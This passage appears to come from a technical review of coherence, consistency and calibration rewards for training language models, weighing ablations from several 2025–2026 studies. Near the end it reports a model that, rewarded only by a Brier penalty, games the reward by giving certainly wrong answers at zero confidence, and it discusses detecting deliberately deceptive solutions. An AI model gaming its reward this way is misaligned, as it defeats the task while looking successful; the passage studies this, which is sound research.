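Removing the coherence penalty lowered accuracy on all six tests, by 1.0 to 8.5 points. On MATH-500, the centred process scores account for about half of the improvement over the answer reward, from 68.4% to 71.8%, and the penalty for the rest. This is the best evidence here that a structural term can improve accuracy when training already rewards right answers.

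But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The AMC test has only 40 problems, so the largest drop is three or four problems. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues average over ten runs but do not make clear whether they trained ten models or tested one model ten times. If they trained only one, the spread across runs does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

Removing the penalty also strengthens the process bonus relative to the answer reward, because it raises the score of every solution with uneven estimates (from 0.54 to 0.70 in the example). A fairer control would rescale the remaining scores to the average they had with the penalty. The penalty's effect may also depend on centring. With the penalty but no centring, the model did slightly worse on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench than with the answer reward alone. The ablation does not include a version with process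 scores but neither the penalty nor centring, which would show how much the penalty contributes without centring.

### A medical reward that mixes both kinds

In medical imaging, a reward based partly on structure and partly on evidence raised both accuracy and the agreement between a model's reasoning and its answers. *MedAD-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer multiple-choice questions about images, such as whether a scan shows an anomaly and where. The model first learned to imitate worked answers and was then trained with GRPO.

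The added reward comes from MedGemma-4B, a medical model that sees the image, the question, the reasoning and the answer. It makes five yes/no judgments, and the reward is the share that come out well:

- The image supports the findings in the reasoning.
- The reasoning invents no findings.
- The reasoning supports the answer.
- The reasoning contradicts neither itself nor the answer.
- The reasoning addresses the question.

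The first two judgments are evidential and the next two are structural. The last compares the reasoning with the question, so it is neither evidential nor structural. A response with a wrong answer gets nothing from this reward, however good its reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues measured consistency by giving three other models the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the image or the answer. A response counts as consistent if most of these models infer from the reasoning the same option that the original model chose.

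| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 90.89% | 94.35% |
| Imitation, then answer reward | 92.76% | 93.71% |
| Imitation, then answer reward and added reward | 95.12% | 97.26% |

As in the law and medical exams, rewarding answers alone raised accuracy but did not make the reasoning more consistent. Consistency fell much less here, though, and the drop could be due to chance. Adding the consistency reward then raised accuracy by 2.4 points and consistency by 3.6, so it was not redundant for either outcome.

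But this does not show that the structural judgments raised accuracy. MedGemma encodes a good deal of knowledge about medical images, and its evidential judgments pass some of it on to the model being trained. Lin and colleagues' purely structural reward raised agreement by far more but left accuracy almost unchanged, as one would expect if the accuracy gain in the medical-image study came from the evidential judgments. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that it did.

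The gain might also have little to do with what the judgments measure. After imitation, the model gave the right answer about 91% of the time, so on many questions all of its attempts were probably right. The answer reward provides no signal on those questions, but the added reward still ranks the attempts. Any sensible way of ranking right answers might have helped somewhat.

GRPO, as Zhang and colleagues use it, also divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose four attempts are all right and well formatted, and MedGemma scores two of them 1 and the other two 0.6. After the division, the first two count as +1 and the others as −1, whether the weight on the added reward is 0.1 or 1/3. So lowering the weight weakens the added reward only on questions where the attempts differ in their answers or formatting.

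Accuracy across the whole benchmark did depend on the weights. It was 93.12% when the added reward had a weight of 0.1 and the answer reward 0.8, 93.88% with those two weights reversed, and 95.12% when the formatting, answer and added rewards had equal weights. With the added reward at a weight of 0.1, the model was only 0.4 points more accurate than with no added reward.

The ± figures that Zhang and colleagues report for accuracy come from testing each trained model five times, so they don't include variation between training runs. They repeated the full method with three other base models, and across all four, accuracy was 4.1 to 5.9 points higher than with imitation alone. But only the 0.8-billion-parameter model was also trained using GRPO with a reward for answers and without the added reward, which is the control needed to tell whether the added reward helps.

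### What an evidence reward adds by itself

*CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward based purely on evidence can improve answers. The model answers questions about collections of documents too long to read at once. It reads 5,000 tokens at a time and carries forward at most 1,024 tokens of notes. The notes contain short facts, along with verbatim excerpts whose relevance is not yet clear. Before a new fact enters the notes, a small fixed model checks whether the cited excerpts support it.

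The evidence reward subtracts 0.20 for each fact that this checker rejects and 0.05 for each invalid operation, such as citing an excerpt that is no longer in the notes. Penalties also count against earlier decisions, so the model can learn that it discarded an excerpt too soon. The main part of this reward compares the model's facts with source text, and no part compares them with one another or with the final answer.

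In the full method, the answer reward has a weight of 0.8 and the evidence reward 0.2. Li and colleagues tested what the evidence reward adds while keeping the answer reward's weight at 0.8. The table shows F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for a 4-billion-parameter model reading 800 documents. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Answer weight | Evidence reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
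|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 80.4 ± 0.85 | 69.9 ± 0.85 |
| 0.8 | None | 81.0 ± 0.70 | 70.5 ± 0.80 |
| 0.8 | Current penalties only | 83.1 ± 0.60 | 73.2 ± 0.70 |
| 0.8 | Current and later penalties | 85.5 ± 0.46 | 76.1 ± 0.56 |

The gains from the first row to the last, which a simpler ablation would report, are 5.1 and 6.2 points. They fall to 4.5 and 5.6 points when both versions use the same answer weight. About half of these smaller gains depends on counting later penalties against earlier decisions.

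The checker keeps unsupported facts out of the notes in every row, so the evidence reward must do more than block false facts. At the end of training, the model with the evidence reward proposed 2.55 facts per 5,000 tokens and had 5.2% of them rejected, while the model with only the answer reward proposed 2.15 and had 13.6% rejected. The evidence reward therefore didn't teach the model to avoid penalties by proposing less. In a separate test with 6,400 documents, the notes of the model with the evidence reward preserved 86.2% of the relevant facts it had read, compared with 74.8% for the model with only the answer reward.

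An evidence reward is therefore not redundant with a reward for right answers, at least in this task. Each test has only 128 questions, but the gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. Given this result, it is also risky to attribute a mixed reward's effect on accuracy to its structural part.

### A cohesion reward without an answer reward

In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed a structural term and kept two evidential ones. Their model reads summaries of what a person searched for and clicked on, groups them, and describes each group as a persona, such as a sports spectator who mainly follows tennis and baseball.

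The reward gives equal weight to cohesion, alignment and truthfulness. Cohesion is structural, because it measures whether the summaries in a group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, using a model that turns text into numerical vectors. The other two are evidential. Alignment measures how many summaries in a group support the persona, and truthfulness measures whether those summaries support the wording of the persona's description. Smaller terms discourage very large or very small groups and the omission of too many summaries.

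None of these terms rewards a right answer. The outcome closest to accuracy is whether the personas predict what the person will look at in the following week. A program ranks about 44,000 items by their similarity to each persona's description. Hit@100 is the share of a person's personas whose top 100 items include something the person looked at that week, averaged over people.

| Reward removed | Cohesion | Alignment | Truthfulness | Hit@100 |
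|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.961 | 0.893 | 0.737 |
| Alignment | 0.457 | 0.929 | 0.876 | 0.724 |
| Cohesion | 0.469 | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.688 |
| Truthfulness | 0.483 | 0.965 | 0.840 | 0.726 |

When Choi and colleagues removed the cohesion reward, Hit@100 fell by 4.9 points, the largest drop of the three and about a fifth of the gain from training. Measured cohesion rose slightly, so the reward would have seemed redundant if judged by cohesion alone.

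It is not very surprising that cohesion survived, because summaries that support the same persona tend to resemble one another, so the alignment reward already favors cohesive groups. Cohesion also still influenced the ablation's result, because Choi and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to test by its average cohesion, alignment and truthfulness on validation data.

The drop in Hit@100 is harder to explain. Choi and colleagues suggest that the cohesion reward helps the model choose candidate groups that better reflect how people behave. But if the final groups were just as cohesive without it, the benefit must have come from something the cohesion score does not capture. For example, the number of personas might have changed, and having fewer, broader personas could affect Hit@100 because it is averaged over each person's personas. The cohesion reward and the prediction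 test also both use the similarity of text vectors, so the reward might favor descriptions that suit the test.

The ablation used one data set and one base model, with a single result per row. With 300 people in the test, the sampling error of each Hit@100 figure is at most about 2.5 points, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, the comparison shows that a structural reward can help prediction even when evidential rewards make it unnecessary for the quality it measures.

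### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether a structural term is redundant alongside rewards for right answers and use of evidence, an experiment must include both rewards and change only the structural term. The five studies come close to this design in different ways.

| Study | Term under test | Class | Separate answer reward | Separate evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Agreement of reasoning with answer | Structural | Yes | No |
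| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Steadiness of step estimates | Structural | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five judgments of the reasoning | Mixed | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Support for facts in the notes | Mainly evidential | Yes | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Cohesion of groups | Structural | No | Yes |

Removing only the structural term would show whether it matters when the evidence reward is present, but not whether its effect depends on that reward. Testing this requires a crossed design, which trains four models, one with both terms, one with neither, and one with each term alone. All four keep the answer reward. The accuracies below are invented to show three possible results.

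| Rewards in training | Substitutes | Independent | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Answer and structural | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| Answer and evidence | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| All three | 84% | 84% | 84% |

If the structural term and the evidence reward are substitutes, removing either one from the full objective changes nothing. Two separate ablations would suggest that both are redundant, and someone who then dropped both would lose 6 points. If they are complements, the structural term adds nothing to the answer reward alone but adds 4 points once the evidence reward is included. A study without an evidence reward, such as Lin and colleagues', would then find no benefit from the structural term. If the two are independent, the structural term adds 2 points with or without the evidence reward, and this is the only case in which we can infer its effect in one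 setting from its effect in the other.

None of the five studies tests a structural term and an evidential one both separately and together. Two do this for other pairs of components, with different results. Li and colleagues trained their model with and without the excerpts it holds for later, and with and without the checker. On HotpotQA, adding the checker raised F1 by 3.8 points without the excerpts and by 4.0 with them, so its effect barely depended on the excerpts. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, consistency training and regrouped questions partly substituted for each other. Consistency training raised agreement between reasoning and answers by 16.3 points with the original questions but by only 9.6 with the regrouped ones. So we can't assume that a term will have the same effect when it's added to a different objective.

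Zhang and colleagues' reward would be convenient for the missing experiment, because MedGemma's judgments of evidence and structure are already separate. They could train three more models, one with the two evidential judgments, one with the two structural judgments and one with all four, and compare these with the model they trained on the answer reward alone. All three would leave out the judgment about whether the reasoning addresses the question.

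Each version would need several training runs. The interaction is the structural term's effect with the evidence reward minus its effect without it, so errors in all four results add to its uncertainty. If accuracy varied between runs by about 0.7 points, as F1 did in Li and colleagues' experiments, the interaction would have a standard error of 0.8 points with three runs per version. An interaction of less than about 2 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Halving the standard error would take 12 runs per version, or 48 in all.

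The experiment should also test directly whether the model's answer depends on what the image shows, since a model can describe an image correctly and still base its answer on something else. One could replace a scan with an otherwise similar one that lacks the anomaly and check whether both the reasoning and the answer change. One could then alter an irrelevant detail, such as the label in a corner, and check that both stay the same.

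## Can coherence help when labels are scarce?

Coherence can make up for some missing labels, because when a relation between two answers actually holds, evidence about one can improve the other. The benefit shrinks as labels are added. One method that uses no labels for a task performs nearly as well as training on thousands of correct labels. But that method depends on what the model learned in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Coherence alone also cannot rule out answers that agree with one another but are wrong.

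### Two samples of 25 days

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A model estimates the chance of rain from 25 days and the chance of dry weather from 25 other days. Each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 0.10, so estimates of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for dry would not be surprising. If we shift both equally so that they add up to 1, the new rain estimate is the average of the old one and 1 minus the dry estimate, here 0.55. Because the two errors are independent, averaging cuts the standard error to 0.10/√2, or about 0.07.

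This is the standard error we would get from 50 days of rain labels. A label for "dry" is also a label for "rain", and the constraint lets the model use it as one. If both estimates come from the same 25 days, they already add up to 1, so the constraint adds nothing.

With equal sample sizes, the constraint always halves the expected squared error, but the absolute gain shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 25 days per question, the squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.005. With 2,500 days, it falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, which hardly matters. This is why ample data was one of the conditions for redundancy.

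The correction can also make a good estimate worse. With 100 days for rain and 25 for dry, the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.10. Moving both estimates equally gives each a standard error of 0.056, which improves the dry estimate but makes the rain estimate slightly worse. Weighting them by sample size reduces both standard errors to 0.045. A strong coherence term applies this weighting automatically if the accuracy term sums the Brier scores over all labelled days, because the estimate with more labels then moves less.

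### What unlabelled examples can rule out

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Suppose one rule predicts rain from the barometer and another predicts it from a satellite picture. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing whether it rained. So before using any labels, we can discard pairs of rules that often disagree. Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum built a general theory of semi-supervised learning on this idea. In their theory, the learner starts with a notion of how compatible a predictor is with unlabelled data.

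A standard result shows how much this can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a set of H predictors contains one that is always right, and a learner picks any predictor that fits all its labels. To get an error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, about (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε labels are enough. For a million predictors, an error rate of 10% and a probability of 95%, this comes to 168 labels. If unlabelled examples rule out all but a thousand predictors, it falls to 99. The reduction is modest because the number of labels depends on the logarithm of H, and it requires the right predictor to be among those that remain.

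As with any coherence check, labels are the only way to detect two rules that are always wrong together, such as two that both invert their instrument readings.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that earlier theorists proved that, in the worst case, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. But that factor depends on the dimension of the data and can be large. Qiu and colleagues argue that it is large for language models.

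### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu and colleagues consider a set of questions with one answer to each. They define the coherence of the whole set as the logarithm of its joint probability under a reference model, called the prior:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

When a language model is the prior, we can put the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and read off the probability of the next answer. Coherence in this sense is broader than the coherence of probabilities, because two answers can be logically compatible and still be unlikely to occur together.

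In their example, someone chooses a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. They choose mayonnaise for both with probability 0.3. The other four combinations pair mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries, and each has probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

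However, mayonnaise on both is not the most accurate choice. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the expected share of questions answered correctly, which is 0.30 for mayonnaise on both and 0.35 for mustard and ketchup. Mustard and ketchup score higher because each is more likely than mayonnaise for its own food. Maximising coherence can therefore lower accuracy even when the prior is exactly right.

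### Short descriptions and what they guarantee

An efficient code can describe a set of answers in about as many bits as its coherence is below zero, so mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits and mustard and ketchup take 2.51. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description. Penalising long descriptions is a classical form of regularisation, which discourages a learner from fitting its labels with an overly complicated rule. With N labels, Qiu and colleagues maximise

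accuracy on the labels − √[(−2 · coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy of every set of answers is within this penalty of its accuracy on the labels. For a set of answers that takes 20 bits and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.48 with 100 labels and 0.15 with 1,000. So coherence matters less as labels accumulate, as in the two-sample example.

But this guarantee is of little use when labels are scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the prior assigns each correct answer a probability of 0.71 given the others. The correct answers take about 500 bits to encode, and the lower bound on accuracy stays below zero until there are more than 2,000 labels, twice the number of questions.

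Answers take fewer bits on average when the prior is closer, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that the closest prior gives the highest lower bound on accuracy, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. They call coherence optimal in this sense.

This sense is narrow, because the method with the highest lower bound need not have the highest accuracy. They also acknowledge that they did not test coherence against other regularisers. Their proof approximates a square root in a way that works only if the description is short compared with log₂(1/δ). For answers that take 500 bits to describe, δ would have to be far smaller than 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

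The theorem also assumes that the joint probability does not depend on the order of the questions. Language models are sensitive to order, and Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the resulting error. The assumption about pretraining matters more, because a pretrained model approximates what people write, which may differ from what is true, as in Dragonevskiy's example of two authors who disagree about coffee.

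They attribute the improvement to supervision from pretraining. Coherence optimisation uses no labels for the new questions, but they treat the pretraining text as the labelled data in a semi-supervised problem. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone is then equivalent to optimising the regularised objective if the number of new questions is right, but they give only a heuristic argument for this.

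### Re-answering questions in the light of other answers

Finding the most coherent set of answers would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues have a model answer every question once, then repeatedly re-answer some of them with other questions and their answers in the prompt. They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In the best version, the model re-answered 75 problems each round, using the other 25 and their current answers as examples. To keep the process stable, the model answered without the examples half of the time.

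Over 40 rounds, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, averaged over 100 runs. The average peak was 45.9%, but finding the peak in each run requires the correct answers. Meta reports 44.4% for its model on this test, so the low starting point may partly reflect the prompt. Examples show the model how to lay out its working and state a final number, which might help even if their answers were wrong. The experiment did not include a control with wrong answers in the same format, which would measure this effect.

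The results also do not follow the theory closely. According to the paper's analysis, the procedure is a better approximation when more of the problems serve as examples. But with 85 examples, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points. This may be because the model then has only 15 problems to re-answer each round, and so improves more slowly.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a related method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, as true or false. The method searches for the labels with the highest value of

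α · mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. Labels contradict each other if they mark two different answers to the same problem as correct, or if they rank response A above B and also B above A.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the total improves. If the total gets worse, it may still keep the change, but does so less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the labels the search found.

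The table shows accuracy on new examples after training on three kinds of labels. The reference labels are correct answers, except on the Alpaca test, where each label is one person's judgment of which response is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
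| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and did better than the human labels on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues write that they were initially very skeptical of these results. They repeated the search on a file without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. The pretraining text may still have contained these public tests, but ICM also worked for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using data that Wen and colleagues say was not in that model's pretraining text. Another reward model scored the assistant, and its average matched that of an assistant trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

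Most of the benefit seems to come from mutual predictability. An older method, CCS, searches a model's internal activity for a direction that satisfies simple logical constraints, and it reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. Removing the contradiction count from ICM made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. The logical constraint was therefore essential on Alpaca, though mainly to prevent this trivial solution.

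Mutual predictability is also more vulnerable to such solutions than Qiu and colleagues' coherence. In the sauce example, choosing mayonnaise for one food makes mayonnaise certain for the other, so the pair has a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible. That would still be true if only one person in a hundred chose that pair, but coherence would fall to −6.6 because it also counts the probability of the first answer.

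Like ConsistRM, ICM replaces labels instead of adding a term to training on them. Except for the gender task, the table compares using no labels with using about 2,000 to 2,600. These comparisons do not show how much ICM would add to 50 correct labels, or how many correct labels would make it redundant.

### Consistency as a route to better answers

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability to written answers, using the same re-answering procedure as Qiu and colleagues. It covers seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth, including inconsistency, confirmation bias and avoiding conclusions that might offend. The procedure reduced the tendency to avoid offence, with signs of further improvement over more rounds. However, only changing the instructions in the prompt worked reliably across the different failures.

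The transfer results fit the redundancy argument. Training on forecasting accuracy also made models more consistent, but no form of training improved forecasting accuracy in the transfer tests. Consistency training on conceptual questions improved one other measure, the ability to clear up conceptual confusion. In about half of the combinations of training and test, training had no benefit or made the model worse. The study is preliminary by its own description.

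It also tests which models make good judges of consistency. A judge model reads another model's answers and measures how well those answers predict one another. The study compares this measure with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. Larger judges agreed better with the ratings if they had only been pretrained, but less well if they had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions and please users. Results for models trained to reason fell in between.

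The test is a correlation with ratings, so it does not show that larger pretrained judges would produce better models, although the study's summary describes the result as a difference in how effective consistency optimisation is. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern for eight rated models, but their experiment is so similar that it may not be independent evidence.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining targets truth while instruction tuning targets people's preferences, including those about style. This fits poorly with the test, because LMArena ratings are based on preferences. If larger instruction-tuned judges had learned more about what people like, their agreement with those ratings should have improved.

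### Spreading one label over many contexts

A coherence term can also extend a label to situations the label does not cover. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents giving a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

They then used Structure-Aware Training to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 facts it had got wrong. The model first trained on the correct answers with varied phrasing. A frozen copy then answered each question without context, and the model trained to give the same answer distribution when related or irrelevant text came first. This second stage uses only a coherence term. The table compares it with the first stage alone and with training on questions and answers based on supporting evidence.

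| Training | No added context | Peer pressure | Misleading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Varied phrasing | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

The term raised average accuracy under pressure from 33.4% for the better baseline to 60.6%, so it was clearly not redundant with either form of label training. Xu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%. That figure matches the gain of 29.7 percentage points over the varied-phrasing baseline, but the drop in accuracy caused by misleading context shrank by about 38%, from 52.0 points for the supporting-evidence baseline to 32.4.

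The comparison leaves out the most relevant control, which is training on the correct answers with the same texts placed before each question. The correct answer to each question is known, so its label can be reused in every context, and ordinary accuracy training might teach the same stability. The experiment also covers only one model and 100 facts, with no repeated runs reported.

### Consistent and wrong

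The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be consistently wrong. False beliefs can support one another, so that each makes the others easier to predict. Training for coherence might spread such beliefs to questions the model used to answer correctly.

Qiu and colleagues reply that the prior makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, because they clash with the pretraining text. To support this, they had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it assessed solutions one at a time. But seeing related solutions together raised the probability of the honest ones more than that of the deceptive ones. This suggests that even a weak model can detect when falsehoods don't fit together.

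Qiu and colleagues go too far in saying that making many answers jointly plausible is equivalent to being truthful. GPT-5 was prompted to make its solutions convincing, not to build one false theory that fits them all. Solutions that share a common textbook error might fit together very well. They say it is unclear whether the signal would detect naturally occurring deception, and they leave open whether the prior is enough to single out one coherent set of beliefs.

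In another of their experiments, coherence rose without any gain in truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly re-answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, with its other answers as context. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which was poorly suited to explaining photosynthesis. An answer on that topic eventually included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup in which this effect was clearest.

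The defence of ICM relies on the right concept being salient, meaning that the pretrained model already tends to sort the examples by it. There is some evidence that truth is often salient. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, so labelling popular beliefs as true would also be fairly coherent, yet ICM found mostly correct labels. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. But when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference and only labels could have supplied it.

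Structure-Aware Training uses labels from the start, but they protect it only on the facts the model learned correctly in the first stage. The frozen copy was still wrong about 8 of the 100 facts, and training the model to match it teaches the model to keep those errors in every context. In their ethics statement, Xu and colleagues warn that the method could make incorrect beliefs harder to correct.

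A few labels may be enough to choose between coherent alternatives. Suppose one set of answers is 90% correct and the other is its exact opposite. Five randomly chosen labels will favor the more accurate set 99% of the time. But if the alternatives differ on only a fifth of the questions, as truth and popular belief might, there is a 33% chance that none of the five falls on a disputed question. So when labels are scarce, it makes sense to find the competing coherent sets of answers first and then collect labels where they disagree.

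## When does a coherence term make a model less accurate or less responsive?

A coherence term makes a model less accurate when the true probabilities do not minimise it, because it then pulls the model away from them however much data there is. Terms that penalise any change in a forecast do this, and they also make the model less responsive to evidence. If the true probabilities do minimise the term, it does not change the ideal optimum, but it can still lower accuracy during training. The best evidence about that risk comes from rewards for calibration, which resemble coherence terms in some ways.

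### Neutral and biasing terms

A coherence term is neutral here if it is lowest at the true probabilities, and biasing otherwise. Adding a neutral term to a proper score therefore does not move the ideal optimum, whatever the value of λ. The penalty on rain and dry is neutral because the true probabilities add up to 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses a neutral term for chains of questions whose probabilities must decrease in order, such as whether more than 1, 5 or 10 millimetres of rain will fall. That term rises only when neighbouring forecasts break the order.

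A penalty on change is biasing. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 for rain on Monday, and on Tuesday the barometer falls, which raises the true chance to 0.9. The expected Brier score of a new forecast p is (p − 0.9)² plus a constant. If we also penalise the distance from Monday's forecast, the loss is

(p − 0.9)² + λ(p − 0.5)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives p = (0.9 + 0.5λ)/(1 + λ).

| λ | Best forecast | Share of the warranted change | Added Brier penalty |
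|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 80% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 9% | 0.132 |

More data would not help, because the penalty applies to the correct forecast itself.

Whether a coherence term is neutral or biasing depends on where it is used and on the accuracy term it is added to. A penalty for answering rewordings of a question differently is neutral when the wording carries no information, but biasing when it does, as in the question about summer written in Australian slang. In the earlier example of a day that will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, a 0/1 reward made three contradictory answers worth 0.2 more than the best consistent set, so a penalty above 0.2 on the contradiction changes which answers score best.

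### Penalising only predictable change

The martingale property allows large changes as long as nobody could have predicted their direction. Suppose that on Monday the barometer is equally likely to fall or rise, and that Tuesday's correct forecast will be 0.9 if it falls and 0.1 if it rises. Monday's correct forecast is the average of these, 0.5, so a penalty on the squared gap between Monday's forecast and that average is zero. A penalty on each change separately is 0.4² either way, which is exactly how much the expected Brier score improves from Monday to Tuesday.

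The only difference is whether we average the changes before or after squaring them. In training data, each Monday forecast is usually followed by just one Tuesday forecast, so there is nothing to average. Nikulkov's stop-gradient gets around this by holding Tuesday's forecast fixed and moving only Monday's. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem because their model receives no new information between answers.

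*Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies a martingale penalty to models that receive between 5% and 100% of the information in each example. For one group of models, the penalty has a weight of only 0.01, is phased in gradually, and is capped. For other models, the weight is chosen by accuracy on validation data, which guards against a penalty that makes a model more coherent but less accurate.

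A penalty on predictable change does not suppress warranted updates, but it also does not restore updates that another term has suppressed. With λ = 0.25, the change penalty in the example leads to forecasts of 0.82 and 0.18. These also average 0.5, so the model still satisfies the martingale property, even though it updates like a Bayesian who underestimates the barometer's reliability.

Common tests would miss this. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the slope test from He and colleagues, in which a negative slope indicates over-reaction, and a second test that compares the squared movement in beliefs with the fall in uncertainty. Here the squared movement is 0.32², or 0.102, and the uncertainty p(1 − p) also falls by 0.102, from 0.25 to 0.148. The model would pass both tests, and the problem is visible only when its forecasts are compared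 with outcomes, because it rains on 90% of the days with a forecast of 0.82.

### How a neutral term can do harm in training

Uninformative answers satisfy most neutral terms, and a model can learn to give 0.5 to every statement much faster than it can learn which statements are true. Half of the runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment with a betting penalty collapsed into uninformative answers. A coherence term can also hurt a model with limited capacity, as in the earlier example of a model that had to give the same forecast for dry every day. With Nikulkov's terms, a large weight lowered final accuracy.

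The terms may also have conflicting gradients. A loss term's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the term fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Two terms conflict when a small step that lowers one raises the other.

A coherence term can make a forecast less accurate early in training, even when it shares an optimum with the accuracy term. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.9, a model forecasts 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for dry, and only the rain question has labels. The accuracy term pushes the rain forecast up, but the coherence term pushes both forecasts down because they add up to 1.3. With λ = 1 and small steps, the rain forecast first falls to about 0.69, then rises as the dry forecast falls, and the two eventually reach 0.9 and 0.1. A run that stopped early would have a worse rain forecast than one without the coherence term. If both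 questions had labels, the terms would not conflict on average, because moving the sum towards 1 would also lower the Brier score.

### Calibration is not coherence

Several groups have tested how adding a calibration reward to a reward for right answers affects accuracy. A calibration reward compares the model's confidence with whether its answer was right, so unlike a coherence term, it uses labels.

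Forecasts can be calibrated without being coherent, or the reverse. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.9 on half of all days and 0.5 on the rest. A model that forecasts 0.7 for rain every day is calibrated, since it rains on 70% of days. If it forecasts 0.1 for dry on the first group of days and 0.5 on the second, those forecasts are calibrated too. But the rain and dry forecasts add up to 0.8 on some days and 1.2 on others, so they are incoherent. A model that always forecasts 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry is coherent but badly calibrated.

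Better calibration can still bring better coherence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a coherence term to state its confidence in each answer, then added up its confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. The totals clustered around 1 on questions like those in training. On other data sets they often exceeded 1, although less than after training for right answers alone.

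A coherence term probably carries more risk than these experiments suggest. It does not penalise mistakes that agree with the model's other answers, even confident mistakes that a calibration reward would penalise.

### Why accuracy and calibration can share an optimum

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states a confidence q, its reward is

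1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence q. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is smallest when q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly.

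This result depends on the correctness reward. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p). A model can therefore get the maximum reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, its accuracy fell to 0% and its Brier score became perfect.

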